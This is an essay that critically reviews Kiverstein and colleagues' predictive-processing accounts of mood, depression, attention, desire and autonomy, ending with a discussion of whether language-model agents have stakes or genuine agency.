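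Kiverstein and colleagues predict that superforecasters, people who are unusually good at forecasting events such as elections and wars, succeed by paying close attention to feelings about how their estimates are going and adjusting their confidence accordingly. They cite figures from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner showing that superforecasters do 65 per cent better than the average person and 30 per cent better than American intelligence agents. These figures are evidence that superforecasters are skilled, but not that attention to feelings explains the skill. Keeping careful records of past forecasts might produce the same accuracy.

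### When mood stops keeping up

*How mood tunes prediction* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2020) applies the account to mood and major depression, including what happens when confidence fails to follow progress. It treats mood as an expectation about how free energy will change, based on how it has been changing lately. Someone who finds berries on several bushes in a row may conclude that spring has arrived and expect more berries throughout the area. Once the bushes are bare, a worse mood lowers those expectations again.

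Low mood helps to correct itself in a healthy person. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a student who arrives at university expecting As and gets Cs. The student feels bad, expects less and tries new ways of studying. Small improvements then exceed the student's expectations and lift their mood.

Kiverstein and his co-authors propose that in depression, the correction of confidence fails because the person learns too little from setbacks. The person keeps expecting faster progress than their circumstances allow and so keeps being disappointed. Eventually they lose confidence in every available action, and nothing seems worth doing. Addiction involves a different failure, in which confidence in taking the drug stays high although the rest of the person's life is getting worse.

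An anonymous reviewer objected that depressed people are underconfident, so it must be wrong to call them excessively optimistic. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the optimism comes first and causes the underconfidence. For example, a child may expect loving parents, meet violence instead, and find that nothing the child does makes any difference.

This reply makes the proposal coherent, but it requires the person to learn from bad outcomes that their actions are useless while failing to learn that their hopes are too high. The evidence for that failure is also indirect. Kiverstein and colleagues cite two sources for the claim that low serotonin makes people insensitive to negative outcomes, but one of them is an experiment on rats.

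The choice rule also has trouble explaining depression. Low precision makes an agent choose almost at random, which fits the frustrated worker who loses confidence and tries more things, but depressed people often stop trying. Kiverstein and colleagues can answer that precision also determines how strongly each affordance attracts a person, so that when precision falls everywhere, nothing attracts them enough to act. This would give precision a second role, because the choice rule covers only the odds of choosing one policy over another.

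In Joffily and Coricelli's model, by contrast, a low mood raises uncertainty, so a depressed person should give too much weight to recent events. They predicted that people would track a changing environment best in a moderate mood, and that depressed and manic patients would both do badly. An experiment that measured how much depressed people learn from a run of losses could help to show whether they learn too much or too little.

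### Attention to unlikely dangers

Predictive processing theorists also use precision to explain attention. On their view, attending to something means giving more weight to the signals from it because one expects them to be reliable. Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues (2020), in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing*, object that people also attend to things because of what is at stake. They imagine someone who walks past the same house every day. One day a Doberman rushes at the fence, barking, and from then on the walker always checks the fence, although the dog is seldom there.

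Ransom and colleagues argue that the walker has no reason to expect a precise signal from the fence, since the dog is unlikely to appear. The consequences of being wrong matter instead. The researchers suggest using expected utility, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1 per cent chance of $1,000 is worth $10, so it deserves more attention than a 90 per cent chance of $1.

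Ransom and colleagues do not think the rate of change of free energy solves the problem. The walker would need to feel anxious before seeing the dog, which would require an error that was already increasing. But the walker doesn't expect the dog to be there, and if the sight of the fence makes their heart beat faster, they have learned to predict that as well. Ransom and colleagues add that if negative valence increases attention and positive valence reduces it, as the 2013 model seems to imply, it is hard to see why people attend so closely to the chance of a large reward.

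Kiverstein and colleagues' best reply uses expected free energy. An agent's model gives a dog bite two probabilities, one for how likely it is under a given policy and one for how much the agent prefers it. Suppose the walker's preference, expressed as a log probability, is −10 for a bite and −0.2 for stepping in a puddle. A 5 per cent chance of a bite then lowers a policy's value by 0.5, while a 50 per cent chance of a puddle lowers it by only 0.1. Checking the fence is worthwhile because the walker can cross the road if the dog is there.

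This explains why the walker looks, but it means abandoning the claim that expected precision explains all attention. It also leaves the feeling of grip without a role, since the walker would check the fence even on a day when everything else was going well. *Sophisticated Affective Inference* (Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) suggests how feeling could still have a role. It simulates an agent whose affective state changes with its beliefs about how possible future outcomes would alter what it believes. Similarly, the walker might become uneasy by imagining the dog. That unease would depend on what the walker imagines, not on how fast errors have been falling.

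Ransom and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned to associate a visual feature with a reward and kept attending to it after the rewards stopped. Neither expected utility nor expected free energy easily explains this, unless people are slow to unlearn the association. They also acknowledge that earlier studies of emotional attention did not directly examine expected precision. They propose experiments that vary the size of a reward separately from the reliability of its cue, which would show how much each contributes to attention.

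## Caring about outcomes, in organisms and in artificial agents

An agent can notice how quickly its errors are falling without knowing which errors are worth removing. The walker checks the fence because a bite would hurt, and an apple attracts a hungry person more than a full one. The rate of error reduction doesn't explain either of these facts. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) try to fill this gap with an account of desire.

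### Predictions that take priority

Predictive processing treats a want as a prediction that the agent acts to fulfil, like the bather's expectation of warmth. The philosopher Colin Klein objects that an agent could also remove the prediction error by changing the prediction. A starving animal could stop predicting that it will eat, which would remove the error even though the animal would die.

The usual reply is that agents hold some predictions too firmly to revise them. In *Beyond Desire* (2020), Andy Clark argues that a single construct can serve as both belief and desire, because some predictions cause actions. Kiverstein and colleagues develop this reply with the idea of "first priors", which they take from Micah Allen and Manos Tsakiris. A first prior is a belief about conditions the body must maintain to stay alive, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 °C. Because this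 temperature is stable, the brain can predict it reliably and automatically gives high precision to any departure from it. The person then warms up or cools down instead of revising the prediction.

Keeping body temperature stable is urgent because people die when it gets too high or too low. Reliable prediction can't fully explain this urgency. People can also predict the colour of their bedroom ceiling very reliably, but they would probably be more puzzled than alarmed if it changed overnight.

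Many human motives have little to do with survival, and thrill-seekers even risk their lives. Kiverstein and his co-authors therefore extend first priors to the habits and skills that belong to a person's way of life, such as drinking coffee in the morning or doing a job. This covers much more of what people want, but a child who longs to see the sea for the first time has no such habit to keep up. They could explain the longing by the general concern to improve one's grip, which they regard as intrinsic to being alive, but then first priors would not be what explains it.

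The 2024 account helps explain why an apple looks inviting to a hungry person. Hunger is a departure from a first prior, so it raises the precision of predictions about eating, and the apple stands out. The same applies to less basic concerns. When a stranger steps into a lift, people move back without deciding to, because they anticipate the discomfort of standing too close.

In the paper on grip, the valence of a whole situation depended on how fast error was falling. The 2024 paper instead defines valence as an individual's sensitivity to what is good or bad for maintaining itself, however fast error is falling. In the earlier paper, frustrated workers also lost confidence in their method and tried something new, but the later one follows Hesp and colleagues in saying that an agent with little confidence should fall back on its habits. These responses are incompatible, and neither paper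 explains when to expect each one.

### Why a large error should move anyone

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer, like Clark, model desires as predictions. They use expected free energy, and one of their examples is a desire for ice cream. Suppose an agent will certainly get ice cream if it goes out and certainly won't if it stays in. Let p be its preference for ice cream, expressed as a probability. Risk, the part of expected free energy that measures how far likely outcomes are from preferred ones, is then −ln p for going out and −ln(1 − p) for staying in. The figures below are made up.

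| Desire for ice cream | p | Risk of staying in | Risk of going out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| Weak | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer hold that the size of the error explains how strongly the agent is driven to act. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why an agent couldn't have a very large error and do nothing about it. They answer that the outcome, such as getting ice cream, has to matter to the agent, and that affect makes it matter.

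But they also model affect as prediction error, arising from first priors, so one can ask their question again. An agent could register that it had departed from a first prior and remain indifferent. Adding another error signal would not explain why the agent cares, so the explanation has to come from some other fact about it. The most promising is that departures from first priors can threaten the agent's existence. Kiverstein had already worked on this idea with the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff and the cognitive scientist Tom Froese.

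### Being the source of one's own values

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask how engineers could build an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They connect this to an old problem in AI, which is that anything a system knows might be relevant to what it is doing, but it can't search through all of it to find out. They argue that organisms largely avoid this problem because they perceive their surroundings in terms of their needs from the start. This contrast between living and artificial agents is new in Kiverstein's work on these questions. The paper on grip didn't draw one, and it cited curiosity-driven robots with approval.

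The proposed solution comes from enactivism, which holds that organisms make sense of the world through their efforts to keep themselves going. For enactivists, an autonomous system is a network of processes that sustain one another. In a cell, for example, the membrane contains the metabolic reactions, and metabolism rebuilds the membrane. The network is precarious because each process would break down without the others. A car engine's parts also work together, but the pistons don't decay as soon as the engine stops running.

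An autonomous system can fail to maintain itself. If it is also adaptive, it can detect when it is heading towards the limits of its viability and adjust before it reaches them. For example, people eat when they are hungry, long before their blood sugar becomes dangerously low. Enactivists add that the agent itself must adjust its relationship with its environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry.

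Robots that continually rebuild their own bodies have proved hard to make, so Ezequiel Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that engineers could instead give robots a way of acquiring habits. A smoking habit, for example, is supported by neural, muscular and environmental processes that depend on the person continuing to smoke, and it dies out if they stop for long enough. So the habit sustains itself and is precarious, although it does the body no good. It also comes with norms, since a lighter or a dry doorway is useful to a smoker in a way it isn't to anyone else. *Bio A.I*, an editorial on enactive robotics, describes work by Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran in which robots spontaneously formed an organised set of habits.

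The problem with this example is that ending a smoking habit is bad for the habit but may be very good for the smoker. A habit can give an agent stakes only if the habit is part of what the agent is. In their 2024 paper, Kiverstein and colleagues say that habits are part of the agent, but also that people can give up coffee or forget a language and remain the same relatively stable system. Losing a single habit usually won't threaten a person's identity, though losing most of them might. A robot with a single self-sustaining habit would therefore have very little at stake.

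### Pendulums and a simulated bacterium

Kiverstein and colleagues want to use the free energy principle to describe autonomy and adaptivity mathematically. One worry is that the principle applies to almost anything. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other through it until they swing in time, and a modeller can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, since neither pendulum can do anything to change its situation. In "adaptive" active inference, by contrast, an agent selects the policy with the lowest expected free energy.

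Their main example of the adaptive kind is a simulation of a bacterium by Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley. Real bacteria find food by alternating between "running" (swimming forwards) and "tumbling" (turning in a new direction). The simulated agent chose between the two by estimating how well each would lead to the observations it preferred, such as a rising concentration of food, and how much it would learn from each. When running looked unpromising, the agent tumbled and learned what tumbling did. Once it had little more to learn from tumbling, running became the better option again. Agents using this strategy reproduced at least some of the food-seeking behaviour of real bacteria.

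Kiverstein and his co-authors interpret the value of each action as a change in free energy, which tells the agent how well it is doing. This fits the idea of valence as a rate of change. They conclude that the agent is adaptive and has a minimal form of sensorimotor agency. Since the agent exists only in a computer, their main contrast is between systems that can regulate their dealings with the world and systems that can't, rather than between biological and artificial systems.

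### Whether the bacterium has anything at stake

If a programmer reversed the simulated bacterium's preferences so that it sought falling concentrations of food, it would swim away from the food. Its free energy would still fall as it got what it preferred, and its feedback would be as positive as before. The simulated bacterium would come to no harm, but a real one with the same fault would starve. An agent can therefore track its progress well and still have nothing at stake, because a programmer set its standard of progress.

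A defender could reply that organisms don't choose their preferences either. Evolution gave bacteria their attraction to sugar, and people learn many of their habits from others. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that values must originate inside the agent. But the enactive view can instead require that the agent depend on satisfying its preferences. When a real bacterium pursues sugar, it maintains the processes that make it do so, whereas the simulated bacterium would keep running whether or not it found any.

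Guckelsberger and Salge make a rival proposal in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* They agree that enactive AI needs a truly intrinsic value function, and suggest empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it senses later. Empowerment depends on the agent's own body, so it is less arbitrary than a preference for sugar. A designer would still have to show that losing empowerment was bad for the agent. In a reader's comment on *AI and Agency*, a Brains Blog interview with Friston, Wolfgang Stegemann objects more broadly that the free energy principle presupposes preferences and goals without explaining how they arise.

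Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that most active inference models specify in advance which policies the agent can choose from. The bacterium chose only between running and tumbling, so it never had to work out which options were worth considering. They hypothesize that an agent with habits would seldom have to do this either, because its history would already have made some things relevant and others not, but the simulation doesn't test this.

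They also raise the possibility that the bacterium is only a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Genuine autonomy might require a material body that exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. In 2019, Froese and Shigeru Taguchi had argued for the stronger claim that meaning can make no difference to an agent in a fully deterministic simulation, because the simulation's dynamics already settle everything it does. On their view, meaning can make a difference only if there is some indeterminacy. Indeterminacy isn't enough, though, since adding randomness to the bacterium's program would not give it any concerns.

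These doubts bring back the contrast between living bodies and computers that the main argument avoids. Some work in artificial life tries to overcome this contrast. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* studies grids of simple cells that follow local rules, to find out whether a pattern in such a grid could form by itself, move about, and hold together when disturbed. Such a pattern would have no metabolism but, unlike the simulated bacterium, it could fall apart.

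### Three objections from enactivists

Several enactivists think the free energy principle is unsuited to describing autonomy. According to the principle, a system keeps returning to a characteristic set of states when something disturbs it. Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argue that such a system's past soon stops affecting it, whereas organisms change in ways that alter which states are possible for them, as in metamorphosis or learning a skill.

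Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptivity depends on history, but deny that every system the principle describes is forgetful. Pendulums are forgetful, but an agent that balances exploring with pursuing its goals needs "metastable" dynamics, in which patterns of activity form and dissolve without the system settling into any of them. They suggest that this flexibility weakens in conditions such as obsessive compulsive disorder, when people get stuck in a cycle of behaviour. The reply shows how an agent could avoid getting stuck, but a metastable system could still move among the same few patterns forever without acquiring a new one. Kiverstein and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had yet built the formal models they need.

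The other two objections concern the Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside, or the reverse. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that applying the free energy principle to a simple class of systems with linear, partly random dynamics required an interface between agent and environment that allowed only symmetrical interaction. If that is true of agents in general, the principle leaves out interactional asymmetry, and therefore adaptivity.

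In response, Kiverstein and his co-authors argue that a real agent can violate the blanket condition for a time while conforming to it on average. They accuse their critics of a "literalist fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a system must literally have every property of a model that describes it. Scientists use idealised models all the time, and a map that leaves out hills can still be useful for driving, though it is less useful for finding out how steep a road is. Here the idealisation removes the asymmetry that the model was meant to help explain, so Kiverstein and his co-authors need to show how to put it back.

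Kathryn Nave objects that living things constantly replace their material and redraw their own boundaries. A modeller has to know how an organism is organised before drawing a Markov blanket around it, so the blanket can't explain that organisation. Kiverstein and his co-authors propose giving each process in the network its own blanket. Process A supports process B when A's actions keep B in the sensory states it needs, and B may support A in the same way. This is a reasonable sketch of how processes could sustain one another while their material changes, but it doesn't fully answer Nave, because the modeller still has to identify A and B first. Kiverstein and his co-authors also describe their case as informal.

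### Language models and AI agents

Kiverstein does not appear to have published a view on large language models. Barandiaran and Almendros, who call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", give the fullest enactive analysis of these models in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They assess language models against three conditions for autonomous agency. A language model fails the individuality condition because it is not produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition because it is not the sustained source of its interaction with the world.

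They also criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistical tricks, and point out that these systems can explain jokes and hold open-ended conversations. Many theorists of embodied cognition thought no computer could do this without the skills of a living body.

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* defends the opposite view, that today's agentic systems are "enactive machines" which construct goals as they operate. Such systems do set their own goals in one sense. An agent asked to fix a program, for example, may decide to write a test first. But it adopts that goal to complete the task it was given, and an enactivist would ask what happens to the agent if the task fails. *Generative models of living development* provides terms for this disagreement. It distinguishes agentic functionality, the ability to coordinate sensing and action around goals, from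 agency-like organisation, which also involves self-maintenance and an individual history. It reserves "genuine agency" for systems with a first-person perspective.

Friston uses a different criterion. In a conversation on the website of VERSES, an AI company, he contrasts large language models with systems that have "authentic agency that can act upon the world". Acting upon the world no longer excludes much, because AI agents that run on language models now use tools, work in teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

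That progress bears on two claims Kiverstein and colleagues made in 2022. The first was that engineers had found it difficult to make artificial agents sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. This is much less true now, because today's agents can often find the few parts that matter in a large body of unfamiliar code, without a metabolism or self-sustaining habits. The second claim was that the information a computer processes means something to its users but nothing to the computer. Better performance doesn't refute that, since an agent may be excellent at finding what matters to somebody else.

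If a system with no stakes can tell what is relevant to a task, then having values of one's own is not the only solution to the relevance problem, and it is harder to use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably, as the 2022 paper does. Enactive ideas may still be useful to engineers, and *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) recommends bringing them into AI. But an engineer who wanted only a capable agent would need a reason to give it stakes of its own.
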